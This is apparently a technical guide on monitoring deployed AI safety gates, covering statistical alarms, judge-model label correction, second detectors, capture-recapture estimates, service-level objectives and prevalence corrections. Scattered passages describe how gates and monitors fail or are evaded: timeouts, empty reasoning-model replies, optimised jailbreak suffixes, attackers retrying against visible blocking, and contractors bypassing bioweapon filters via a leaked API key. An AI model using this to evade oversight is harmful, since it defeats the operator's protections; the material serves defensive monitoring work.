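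The lower bound is anytime-valid, so engineers can check it after every batch of labels. If *U*₀ has a 2.5% chance of being too low and *L*ₜ has a 2.5% chance of ever being too high, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. This holds however the traffic changes, as long as the engineers use a bound designed for a changing average. *Detect harmful shifts with RiskMonitoring*, MAPIE's documentation for an open-source version, gives an example in which *U*₀ is 8% and the alarm fires when the lower bound passes 13%.

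To test the rule, Podkopaev and Ramdas gave distorted images of handwritten digits to a network trained on clean ones. They set the alarm to detect a 10-point rise in the error rate. Shifting the digits within the image was the only distortion that consistently made the network less accurate, although a person would arguably find it the mildest.

The rule needs many labels when errors are rare. The simplest way to calculate *U*₀ is Hoeffding's inequality, which adds a margin of

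√(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*)

to the observed error rate, where δ is the allowed chance that the bound is too low. With 1,000 labels and a δ of 2.5%, the margin is √(3.69 / 2,000), or 4.3 percentage points. That is more than eight times the example gate's false-positive rate of 0.5%. Reducing the margin to half a point would take about 74,000 labels.

Hoeffding's inequality is cautious because it allows for the largest possible variance, which occurs at an error rate of 50%. Bounds that adapt to the observed variance are tighter. In a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, the margin was about 2.5 points with 1,000 labels. The gain is greater when errors are rarer. If the gate wrongly flags 5 of 1,000 harmless requests, an exact binomial calculation gives an upper bound of about 1.2%, a margin of 0.7 points.

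False flags and misses need separate alarms. The example gate makes 5,095 errors a day, and 4,995 of them are false flags. If recall fell from 90% to 50%, the overall error rate would rise only from 0.51% to 0.55%, so an alarm on that rate would probably not detect the change. For misses, it helps to run one alarm in each score band, where every item has the same chance of selection. Combining bands would require weights of up to 1,000, which would make the confidence bounds much wider.

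Another weakness is that averaging over the whole period since launch delays the alarm. Suppose the error rate is 1% for 100 days and then jumps to 3%, and the alarm limit is 2%. The running average takes another 100 days to reach the limit, even with perfect labels. *Monitors*, in the GLIDE library's user guide, recommends averaging only the most recent batches when a quick response matters.

Podkopaev and Ramdas also describe starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any test fires. The guarantee is then an average of at least 1/δ steps before a false alarm, or 100 steps when δ is 1%. With one batch of labels a day, that is at worst about one false alarm every three months on average. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses betting tests to monitor a risk without assuming how the traffic will change. Methods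 of this kind test the current error rate instead of the running average, so a long good record doesn't delay them in the same way.

### Correcting machine labels with a few human ones

A language model can label thousands of requests for the price of a few human labels, but its mistakes bias any rate calculated from them. Prediction-powered inference uses a small human-labelled sample to measure that bias and subtract it. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine this correction with Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm. At each step, the estimated error rate is

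η × *M*(unlabelled) + *H*(labelled) − η × *M*(labelled),

where *M* is the error rate according to the machine labels, *H* is the error rate according to people, and "labelled" refers to the items that people labelled. The number η controls how much the estimate relies on the machine.

Suppose the example service wants to know what share of its 5,895 daily flags are false. Reviewers label 300 of them and find that 255, or 85%, are false flags. A judge model labels the same 300 and finds only 237, or 79%, because it wrongly considers 18 harmless requests harmful. Among the other 5,595 flags, the judge puts the share at 80%. With η at 1, the corrected estimate is

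80% + 85% − 79% = 86%.

The standard error is about 1.5 points, compared with 2.1 for the human labels alone. Reviewers would have to label about twice as many flags to get the same precision without the judge.

The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, because the correction measures the judge's errors on the same traffic. A poor judge only makes the estimate noisier, and engineers can limit this by lowering η, down to 0, where the formula doesn't use the judge's labels at all. The best value of η depends on how closely the judge's labels follow the human ones. It has to be chosen from earlier batches, since choosing it from the current batch could bias the result. The method treats the human labels as correct, so it can't detect a change in how reviewers apply the policy.

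The prediction-powered alarm gave a modest gain in the paper's language-model experiment. The monitored model, Qwen2-VL-2B, is small and answered questions from exams and other public collections. Each step supplied one question with its true answer and 15 with only machine labels. From step 200, Zhang, Cai and colleagues introduced harder questions that a larger model had failed. The running error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. An alarm using only true labels fired at about step 530, a delay of about 250 steps, and the prediction-powered alarm fired at about step 500, a delay of about 220.

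Better labelling models led to earlier alarms. When η was adjusted during the run, the alarm came at step 509 on average with the weakest of five labelling models and at step 450 with GPT-4.1, the strongest. With η fixed at 1, the weakest model's alarm came at step 528, barely earlier than with true labels alone. The default settings allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm over the whole run. An operator who wanted fewer false alarms would have to accept longer delays.

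Delays can also last many weeks. GLIDE's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift* simulates an assistant that gives false information in 28% of conversations, with a limit of 30%. Each week a judge labels 100 conversations and people label 20 of them. After week 15 the true rate climbs steadily, and it passes the limit in week 18. The alarm fires 20 weeks later, in week 38, when the rate has reached about 55%.

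Recalculating an ordinary confidence interval every week is unreliable, because the interval exceeded the limit four times in a 50-week simulation with no drift. GLIDE's *Scientific Validity of PPI Mean Monitoring* makes a similar comparison over 250 simulated streams. The prediction-powered and labels-only alarms both kept false alarms near zero, well below the permitted 20%, and the prediction-powered alarm detected abrupt changes sooner and more often.

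These examples all involve common errors, and the method helps much less with the gate's misses, which are rare. Suppose a good judge labels the requests that passed the gate, catching 78% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones. Each day it would find only 78 misses and produce about 9,940 false flags. Its labels would be so weakly correlated with the true ones that even the best η would reduce the variance of the estimate by less than 1%. The judge is far more useful for choosing which requests people should read, because about one in 128 of the requests it flagged would be a miss, compared with one in 10,000 of all passed requests.

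### Monitoring without new labels

Some methods use no labels after launch. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) trains a second model to predict the size of the first model's errors. The method uses labelled data from before launch to choose a cutoff between large and small predicted errors. After launch, it tracks the share of items above the cutoff and raises an alarm when a lower bound on that share exceeds the original rate of large errors plus a tolerance.

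The second model, the error estimator, doesn't have to be very accurate. It only has to rank most of the large errors above the small ones. The experiments used four tables of data, including house prices and credit records. To create shifts, the researchers removed most or all of a subgroup from the training data and gradually brought it back in production. The error estimators explained less than 30% of the variation in errors but still identified 40% to 90% of the large ones. In almost all cases, fewer than 25% of their detections were wrong, although the share sometimes reached 40%.

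Without labels, the false-alarm guarantee depends on the share of all items that the second model wrongly marks as large errors. Averaged over the time since launch, that share must not rise above its original level. Amoukou and colleagues don't claim that this condition always holds exactly, but they found only small violations in their tests. For a safety gate, a new customer's harmless but unusual work could easily violate it. If the second model marked all of the novelists' fiction as likely errors, for example, the alarm could fire even though the gate was handling most of the fiction correctly.

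The assumption also doesn't protect against missed alarms. If an attacker finds wording that the gate scores as harmless, the second model may well predict no error for it, because that model learned from old errors and a new attack need not resemble them. The models in these experiments failed on subgroups that the researchers had chosen, not on inputs that an attacker had found by searching for failures.

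Zhang, Cai and colleagues criticise label-free methods because their assumptions are hard to check and they usually need many samples. In their image-classification test, the error rate passed the permitted level at step 600. The prediction-powered alarm fired at about step 760 and the labels-only alarm at about step 800, while a different label-free method never fired. A label-free alarm can be a useful prompt to label more items, but the lack of an alarm is weak evidence that the gate is working.

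### Using a second detector to find misses

An operator can also look for misses by running a different, slower detector offline over traffic that the gate let through.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a large audit of this kind. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the filters and the logging. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the affected period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

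The second model reduced a review of 133 million chats to one of 92 transcripts. But the reassurance depends on Sonnet 5's recall, since the 92 could not include a harmful transcript that it failed to flag. Reading flagged transcripts measures the detector's precision. To estimate its recall, reviewers would need a random sample of the transcripts it didn't flag, or a test with known harmful ones.

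Anthropic now runs a second detector continuously. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude assesses each conversation immediately after it replies. The system adds a short instruction, and Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, how urgently it needs human review, whether Claude refused, and the reasons for the assessment. The computation from reading the conversation is still in memory, so the overhead is small. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), gives a figure of less than 2%.

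On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with that classifier rather than the recall that matters most to an operator, which would also count the harmful conversations the classifier missed.

The better evidence comes from its use. Zhang, Xia and colleagues report that since June 2026 it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. According to 凤凰网, one investigation found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single API customer. A false-positive rate of 1% would still mean about 10,000 false flags a day at the example service, too many for most teams to read. According to the same report, Anthropic groups each day's flags by organisation and sends accounts with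 repeated high-risk flags to its safety team. This makes large campaigns easier to find, though a user who makes one harmful request could go unnoticed.

Anthropic keeps these assessments hidden and doesn't use them to block requests. In a test that 凤凰网 describes, using self-assessment to block attacks in real time reduced the attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because they could see which requests were blocked and try again. A silent detector doesn't give attackers this feedback, so they can't easily select for requests that pass both the gate and the detector, which makes the detector more useful for auditing.

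However, if a prompt persuades Claude that a harmful task is legitimate, Claude may repeat that view in its self-assessment of the conversation. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, argues that a small separate classifier at least doesn't rely on the manipulated model for its verdict. O'Shei doesn't support this argument with measurements, and self-assessment has found misuse that other detectors missed.

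### Capture–recapture

Two detectors also make it possible to estimate how many harmful requests both missed. Ecologists count fish the same way. They catch some, mark and release them, and later catch a second group. If a tenth of the second group have marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the population.

For a gate, people first confirm which flags from each detector are truly harmful. If the gate caught *a* harmful requests, the second detector caught *b*, and both caught *m* of the same ones, the estimated total is

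*a* × *b* / *m*.

Suppose the gate catches 900 harmful requests in a day, the second detector catches 800, and 720 appear in both groups. The estimated total number of harmful requests is 900 × 800 / 720 = 1,000, so the gate missed 100. The second detector found 80 of those, and both detectors missed the other 20.

The formula assumes that the second detector is equally likely to catch requests the gate caught and requests the gate missed. But requests that are hard for one detector are often hard for another, because both learned from similar examples or because an attacker disguised the request well. The overlap is then larger than the formula assumes, so the estimated total is too small. The table compares two cases with 1,000 harmful requests.

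| | Independent detectors | Shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by the gate | 900 | 900 |
| Caught by the second detector | 800 | 800 |
| Caught by both | 720 | 780 |
| Estimated total | 1,000 | 923 |
| Estimated misses by the gate | 100 | 23 |
| True misses by the gate | 100 | 100 |

If the two detectors shared blind spots, the operator would estimate the gate's recall at 97.5% when it is 90%. The operator could not detect this error from the counts, because another 200 harmful requests in a disguise that neither detector could recognise would leave the counts and the estimates unchanged.

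The estimate can also be too high. If the gate specialises in biological weapons and the second detector in fraud, they will flag few of the same requests even if each finds almost everything in its own field. Calculating a separate estimate for each type of harm reduces this problem. Within a single category, though, shared blind spots are the more likely source of error, so it is safer to read the result as a rough minimum.

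The estimate can get worse as the gate improves. Zhang, Xia and colleagues report that self-assessment has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers, which is a good use for the misses it finds. But a gate trained on one detector's findings learns to catch what that detector catches. The two then catch more of the same cases, and a growing share of the remaining misses are ones that neither can find.

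A random audit sample avoids this problem because the requests people read are chosen at random rather than by a model. The selection is therefore independent of the gate's mistakes, including those on attacks that no detector recognises. However, random auditing finds very few misses for the labour it takes, so an operator needs the second detector to find examples and the random sample to put an upper bound on how many misses could remain.

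## Setting service-level objectives for a safety gate

Audits, replay sets and alarms give a gate's operator new figures every day. Someone has to decide which figures are good enough and which are bad enough to wake an engineer at night. Companies that run large websites decide this in advance by setting service-level objectives, a practice Google developed to keep its online services running. The practice works well for checking that a gate is running, but less well for misses, which are rare, vary in how much harm they do and are partly under an attacker's control.

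### Indicators, objectives and error budgets

Google's *Service Level Objectives* defines a service-level indicator (SLI) as a "carefully defined quantitative measure" of one aspect of how well a service works. O'Reilly's *The Reliability Stack* points out that Google's later handbook mostly uses a narrower definition, the number of good events divided by the number of all events. A service-level objective (SLO) is a target for an indicator over a stated period. For example, an operator might aim for the gate to score 99.9% of requests over 30 days.

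The error budget is the number of bad events that the objective allows. The example service receives 30 million requests in 30 days, so an objective of 99.9% allows 30,000 of them to go unscored. Google's *Implementing SLOs* treats objectives as the basis for reliability decisions, because a team can then compare each fault with an agreed allowance instead of arguing about it.

The burn rate is how fast the service uses its budget, divided by the allowed rate. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts 30 days. If 1.44% of requests go unscored, the burn rate is 14.4 and the budget would last 50 hours. The example service handles about 41,700 requests an hour, so about 600 would go unscored in the first hour, which is 2% of the budget. If the gate stopped completely, the burn rate would be 1,000 and the budget would last 43 minutes.

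### Burn-rate alerts

Google's *Alerting on SLOs* describes several simpler alerts and explains why each one fails. The most obvious one fires whenever the error rate over the last ten minutes exceeds the permitted 0.1%, but it could fire 144 times a day for a service that still met its objective.

If engineers instead set the alert to go off only after the error rate had been high for an hour, a total failure would use up more than the whole month's error budget before anyone was alerted. A fault that came and went might never set off the alert, because the timer restarts whenever the error rate drops.

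A single burn-rate limit also misses steady burn just below it. An alert that fires at a burn rate of 36 over one hour never fires at a steady rate of 35, which exhausts the budget in 20.5 hours. Google therefore recommends several limits, each with a long and a short window. The table applies three of them to the example service's 30,000 unscored requests.

| Burn rate | Long window | Short window | Budget used | Unscored requests | Response |
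|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4 | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 2% | 600 | Call an engineer at once |
| 6 | 6 hours | 30 minutes | 5% | 1,500 | Call an engineer at once |
| 1 | 3 days | 6 hours | 10% | 3,000 | Open a ticket for the next working day |

An alert fires only when the burn rate is above the limit in both windows. The long window ensures that the fault has used a meaningful part of the budget. The short window shows whether the fault is still happening, so the first alert stops about five minutes after a repair instead of an hour later. Serious faults still trigger the first alert quickly. For example, if the gate stopped scoring, the one-hour average would pass 1.44% in about 52 seconds.

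### Indicators for a gate

A gate needs several indicators because it can fail in several ways. The objectives below are invented for the example service.

| Indicator | What to measure | Example objective |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of answered requests that the gate scored | 99.9% over 30 days |
| Valid scores | Share of calls to the gate that returned a usable score | 99.9% over 30 days |
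| Delay | Share of scores that arrived within 300 milliseconds | 99% over 30 days |
| Replay recall | Share of replayed harmful items that the gate flagged | 94% over 28 days |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless requests flagged, estimated from an audit | At most 0.6% over 7 days |
| Harm that gets through | Upper confidence limit on harmful requests passed | Below 5,000 over 30 days |
| Snapshot age | Share of hours with a snapshot under 7 days old that matches the versions in service | 99% over 90 days |

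Delay affects safety as well as user experience. Many systems wait only a limited time for a score, then either send the reply unscored, which reduces the gate's coverage, or refuse the request, which blocks some harmless requests. Long prompts usually take longest to score, so timeouts may be concentrated among them even when the average delay is acceptable.

Auditing the false-positive rate takes few labels. In the earlier example, labelling 500 of a day's 5,895 flags gives a 95% interval of about 0.48% to 0.52% for the rate. Missed harm is much harder to measure. Even with the 120,000 labels a month in the earlier audit, the estimate of about 3,000 misses has an interval of roughly 2,200 to 3,800.

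The objective for harm applies to the upper limit of the interval. If it applied to the estimate alone, a team could label very few requests, happen to find no misses and report success. With the upper limit, labelling fewer requests makes the objective harder to meet.

When a safety gate has several stages, the operator should measure recall after the last one. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's two-stage system for finding misconduct by Claude in the company's internal work. The second stage cut false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true positives, a loss that would not have shown up in measurements of the first stage alone.

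The same system reads only a sample of some traffic, such as 25% of one group of potentially impactful actions and 0.2% of some other traffic. Coverage for a monitor like this should be the share of the intended sample that it actually read.

### Why coverage comes first

The other indicators can look healthy even when a gate isn't running on part of the traffic. Replayed attacks may still reach a working copy of the gate, and an audit that samples from the gate's own log can't include requests the gate never logged.

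Anthropic disclosed a failure of this kind in its *Risk Report* (14 August 2026). In May 2025, the company released its first models with blocking classifiers against biological weapons. But The Next Web reports that, until April 2026, those classifiers did not screen its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk with Claude or rate its answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges, or roughly 400,000 a day.

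Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted them, and Anthropic acknowledges that many vendors could not have screened out someone seeking such a weapon. It also thinks such a person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors before April 2026.

A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so reviewers received no record of suspicious traffic. The number of flags from these platforms would have been zero whether or not anyone had misused Claude.

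Anthropic could investigate later only because it still had the raw transcripts. The review found no clearly concerning misuse, though staff found a handful of conversations with both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short, but that there was now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Its February report had not considered the platforms as a source of risk, and Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk at that time from very low to low.

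In a second failure on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key, which let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it learned from an outside tip.

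A coverage indicator could have revealed the first failure within minutes if Anthropic had taken the total number of requests from a source that the gate's settings can't affect, such as the servers that run the main model. If the same flag removes a request from both the gate's log and the total, coverage stays at 100%. The blog post *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026) recommends keeping logging independent of the blocking switch and automatically comparing the number of requests that enter a system with the number that leave it.

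The operator also has to calculate coverage separately for each route to the model. Suppose one contractor platform sends 500 of the example service's million daily requests. If the gate scores none of them, coverage for that platform is zero, but overall coverage is still 99.95% and the burn rate is only 0.5, so none of the alerts in the table would fire.

However, separate alerts for small routes can be noisy. A platform with 500 requests a day sends about 21 an hour, so a single unscored request gives an hourly burn rate of about 48. Google suggests combining small services that share a cause of failure, but warns that the combined figure can hide the complete failure of one of them. An operator can combine small routes for burn-rate alerts and add a rule for each route, such as an alert after 20 consecutive requests without a score. On the example platform, that alert would fire in about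 an hour if scoring stopped completely.

The operator can also send known harmful items along each route at regular intervals and check that the gate flags them. This tests the whole path, including the logging, and works even where real attacks are very rare. Google warns that successful artificial requests can hide failures among real ones, so the operator should count the two separately.

These checks cover only routes the operator knows about. In August 2026, Anthropic found the transcripts missing from its search for cybersecurity incidents while assembling records for METR, an outside evaluator. An operator can look for unknown routes by comparing the traffic on its listed routes with the total its model servers handled or the total it billed.

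It can also make the gate harder to bypass. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, written after those incidents, describes controls the company is building to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

### Missing scores that look like real ones

A gate can receive every request and still fail to score some of them. Leong found this problem in reasoning models, which generate hidden reasoning before they answer. The reasoning and the answer share one token limit. If an engineer sets a low limit because the answer is only a short score, the model can use all the tokens on reasoning and return an empty reply.

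When a model's reply contains no valid score, the code that reads it may fill in a default. If the default is below the threshold, the gate passes the request, and the default looks like an ordinary score in the log. With a limit of 16 tokens, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each returned 0 valid scores out of 100.

o3 needed a higher token limit to score harmful prompts than harmless ones. About half its replies to harmless prompts contained a valid score at a limit of 46 tokens, but harmful prompts with optimised suffixes, like those in Leong's alarm tests, needed a limit of 117 to reach the same rate. At a limit of 80, o3 would therefore score most of the harmless prompts but fewer than half of the attacks. Leong measured this difference only on o3 and couldn't tell whether the harmful content, the suffix or the length of the prompts caused it.

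This makes the overall share of valid scores a poor safeguard on its own. At the example service, 0.1% of requests are harmful. If all of them produced empty replies and every harmless request produced a valid score, the share would still be 99.9%, which meets the objective. The operator should therefore also measure this share separately on the replayed harmful items.

Leong recommends treating empty replies as failures. The code should record "no score" instead of a number, then retry with a higher limit or use a backup classifier. If neither works, the request counts against the coverage budget.

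### Why recall needs longer windows

Coverage alerts can use short windows because the service counts every request. Recall on replayed items comes from a much smaller sample. Suppose the operator draws 500 new items a day from a large collection of labelled attacks, and the gate's true recall on that collection is 95%. The standard error of each day's figure is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 500) = 0.97%,

or about one percentage point. Daily figures between 93% and 97% are therefore normal even when nothing has changed.

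Hourly figures are much less reliable. A recall objective of 94% permits a miss rate of 6%. With about 21 items an hour, three misses in an hour would be more than twice that rate, giving a burn rate above 2. At a true recall of 95%, the gate would meet the objective but still miss three or more items in about 8.5% of hours, so an alert at a burn rate of 2 would fire falsely about twice a day.

An alert set at Google's burn-rate limit of 14.4 has the opposite problem, because it would fire only if the gate missed at least 19 of the 21 items. With a 90% objective, it could never fire, because a gate that caught nothing would have a burn rate of only 10. Google gives a similar warning about services with a 90% availability target.

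Limits for recall are therefore better based on the standard error. Daily recall below 90% would be about five standard errors under the usual 95%, which is good reason to call an engineer. A fall to 93% could be due to chance on a single day but would be clear within a week, when the standard error is about 0.4 points. Over 28 days it is about 0.2 points, small enough to judge whether the gate met an objective of 94%.

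Replaying the same 500 items every day removes most of this variation, so it detects changes in the gate sooner. But if recall on those items is 95%, recall on the whole collection could be a couple of points higher or lower.

### Where the comparison with uptime breaks down

An ordinary outage affects whichever users happen to be online, but attackers can look for conditions that make a gate fail and create them repeatedly. The example service's 99.9% objective allows 30,000 unscored requests a month, which is about how many harmful requests it receives. If attackers learned that very long prompts made the gate time out, every harmful request could go unscored without breaking the objective.

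Recall per request is also a misleading measure of protection because people can try repeatedly. If the gate catches 90% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one through. An attacker who learns from each refusal will probably do better. Operators can count how many different accounts get harmful requests through and how often each one succeeds, because 3,000 misses call for a different response if they all come from one account than if they are spread over 3,000.

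Some misses also do far more harm than others. Suppose ten of the example service's 1,000 daily harmful requests concern weapons that could kill thousands of people. If the gate went from catching nine of those ten to catching none, overall recall would fall only from 90% to 89.1%.

Setting a separate objective for each severity level would reveal the change. Zhang and colleagues similarly report one detection rate for all potentially harmful conversations and another for high-priority ones. A service could require higher recall on replayed weapons requests than on insults and test the rarest categories mainly with artificial traffic.

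The most serious objection to an error budget is that it can look like permission for harm. SoundCloud's *Alerting on SLOs like Pros* explains the usual premise that some errors are acceptable as long as the service stays within its objective. That is reasonable when a song fails to load, but few people would accept it when a safety gate lets through instructions that help someone build a weapon.

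Every gate with a threshold already lets some harm through, which partly answers the objection. The example gate misses about 100 harmful requests a day whether or not anyone records that number, and a written objective at least lets managers, auditors or regulators challenge it. But the objection is a serious one if a team treats the unused part of a budget as room for more misses. Website teams often use spare budget to release new features faster. An operator shouldn't similarly loosen the gate because a month had few misses.

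For the most serious harms, operators can set no error budget and treat every confirmed miss as an incident, however good the overall rate is. This differs from setting an objective of 100%, which no audit could verify.

Alerts also arrive too late to help meet very strict objectives. Google calculates that a total failure would use up the monthly error budget of a 99.999% objective in 26 seconds, less time than many monitoring systems take to collect one measurement. A team can only meet such an objective by designing the system so that a total failure is very unlikely.

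For a gate, this can mean withholding the reply whenever there is no valid score. If the example service did this for all traffic and had exactly 99.9% coverage, it would stop about 1,000 more harmless requests a day than the 4,995 it stops now, an increase of a fifth. It could stop fewer by withholding unscored replies only when a simple first check links the request to a grave harm.

False flags and misses need separate budgets because a combined budget can hide an increase in misses. Under the earlier assumptions about the gate's logits, raising the threshold until the false-positive rate fell to 0.4% would prevent about 1,000 false flags a day but increase misses from 100 to about 114. A combined budget would show a large improvement even though 14% more harmful requests got through.

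### What laws and official guidance require

The main official texts require or recommend monitoring after deployment, but they don't specify how well a gate has to perform. Under Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, providers of high-risk AI systems must collect and analyse data on the systems' performance throughout their lifetime. The high-risk category covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so it doesn't automatically include a general chatbot or its safety gate. The European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules in November 2025, so providers need to check which dates now apply.

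Article 55 of the Act is more relevant to companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose models. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, and track and report serious incidents. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives these companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter includes commitments to monitor models after release.

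The voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework*, published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends monitoring AI systems in production according to a plan. The UK's AI Security Institute, a research body and not a regulator, published principles in 2025 for evaluating safeguards against misuse. These recommend that developers plan how they will reassess those safeguards after deployment. Neither document sets a minimum coverage or recall for a safety gate, so operators have to choose their own figures and be ready to justify them.

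## Telling a change in risk from a change in the measurement

When an indicator moves, the operator has to find out whether users are sending more harmful requests or the measurement has changed. The flag rate, which most operators watch, can't answer this alone because it depends on three quantities:

flag rate = recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence).

In the example service, the gate flags 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.5% × 99.9%, or 0.59%, of requests. If that rate rises to 0.68%, prevalence may have doubled to 0.2%, or the false-positive rate may have risen from 0.50% to 0.59%, as in the earlier alarm example. The gate misses 100 more harmful requests a day if prevalence doubled, but no more than before if the false-positive rate rose.

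A steady flag rate is no more informative. If prevalence doubles while recall halves to 45%, the gate still flags 900 harmful requests a day and total flags only go from 5,895 to 5,890, but missed harmful requests rise from 100 to 1,100. Precision stays at 15%, so reviewers who read only flagged requests would not notice the change. Prevalence could easily rise as recall falls, since an attacker who finds wording that gets past the gate has a reason to reuse and share it.

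### Correcting the flag rate for known errors

An operator who knows the gate's recall *r* and false-positive rate *f* can solve the equation for prevalence:

prevalence = (flag rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to the verdicts of language models. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a survey in East Africa, where 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and given a false positive for 1 of 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from estimating the false-positive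 rate from a single error among 32 people.

Safety gates have the same weakness. If the example service's flag rate rises to 0.68% and the operator assumes the old error rates, the formula gives a prevalence of 0.2%. That is correct if harm has doubled, but if the false-positive rate has instead risen to 0.59%, the true prevalence is still 0.1%. An error of 0.09 percentage points in the assumed false-positive rate therefore doubles the estimate. An error in the assumed recall has much less effect. At the usual flag rate, assuming a recall of 80% instead of 90% would raise the estimate only from 0.10% to 0.11%.

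About 85% of flags are false, so the formula subtracts the false-positive rate from a flag rate that is only slightly larger. With the earlier interval of 0.36% to 0.64% for the false-positive rate, the usual flag rate would give a corrected prevalence anywhere from 0.26% down to an impossible negative value. Estimating prevalence to within a tenth of its true value would take about 2.4 million labelled harmless requests.

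Labelling flagged requests takes far less work. The earlier sample of 500 flags gave an estimated precision of 12% to 18%, so the gate catches between about 700 and 1,060 harmful requests a day. Dividing those counts by a recall of 90% and by the total number of daily requests gives a prevalence of 0.08% to 0.12%. This method doesn't need a separate estimate of the false-positive rate, but it works only if recall hasn't changed.

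No correction works when the gate flags nothing, because the formula then returns zero or a negative number whatever the true failure rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored a deployed transaction agent and flagged nothing in one batch of conversations. On other batches, the paper's rough correction multiplied the reported rate by three to six, because the judge found only about a fifth of the kinds of failure present.

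The correction also requires error rates that apply to the traffic being measured. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a mismatch in the assumed error rates biases the result in proportion to 1/*J*. Youden's *J*, the paper's measure of a judge's quality, is recall minus the false-positive rate. The example gate has a *J* of 0.895, so this factor increases the bias only slightly, but the increase is large for weak judges.

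In Fiedler's main experiment, judges graded two small models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5. Using one set of error rates for both models could rank the less accurate model higher on biology with high confidence. An operator who replaces the monitored model should therefore measure the judge's error rates again on the new model's replies, even if the judge stays the same.

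### Label-shift estimators

Many gates return several categories, such as weapons, fraud and harmless. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) extends the correction to this case. Engineers first use old labelled data to calculate how often the gate gives each verdict to inputs from each true category. They then solve a set of linear equations to find the mix of true categories that would produce the new mix of verdicts. With only two categories, harmful and harmless, the method reduces to the Rogan–Gladen formula.

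Lipton and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that detects pneumonia in X-rays. The model finds pneumonia in about 0.1% of patients for months, then in 5% one week in January. If pneumonia looks the same in January as it did in August, the model's error rates for sick and healthy patients are unchanged, and doctors can calculate the new prevalence without new diagnoses.

The method requires the classifier and the range of inputs within each category to stay fixed. The mix of verdicts then changes if and only if the mix of true categories changes, so the estimator treats every change in verdicts as a change in prevalence. Suppose a gate update raises the flag rate from 0.59% to 0.66% on identical traffic. The estimator would report a prevalence of 0.18%, an increase of almost 80%. New harmless traffic that didn't resemble the old would cause the same kind of error.

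The same data can give very different estimates of prevalence, depending on what is assumed to have stayed the same. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, compare two assumptions. Stable class-conditional scores means that harmful items and harmless items each keep the same distribution of scores. A stable calibration curve means that an item with a given score is as likely to be harmful as before. If the example service's flag rate rises from 0.59% to 0.68%, stable class-conditional scores imply that prevalence doubled to 0.2%. With a stable calibration curve, 15% of flagged requests and 0.01% of passed ones are still harmful, so prevalence rose only to 0.114%. If new harmless traffic caused the rise in flags, both assumptions are wrong and prevalence hasn't changed.

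Neither assumption clearly fits a gate. Attackers decide what they want before they write the text, which supports assuming stable scores within each class, but reviewers judge harm by reading the text, which supports assuming a stable curve. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that both assumptions can fail together, as in an epidemic, when more people have a disease and mutations may also change its symptoms. A wave of attacks can similarly bring both more harmful requests and new wording.

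Wu and Resnick recommend a more accurate classifier because the choice of assumption matters less when the classifier separates the classes better. They used Perspective API to estimate the share of toxic comments on news topics each week in 2022, after calibrating it on comments from August 2021. The average was about 13% on YouTube, 9% on Twitter and 8% on Reddit, but the techniques gave a range of estimates for each week. They also had to assume that Perspective stayed the same. An update like the one Pozzobon and colleagues detected would have looked like a change in how people behaved.

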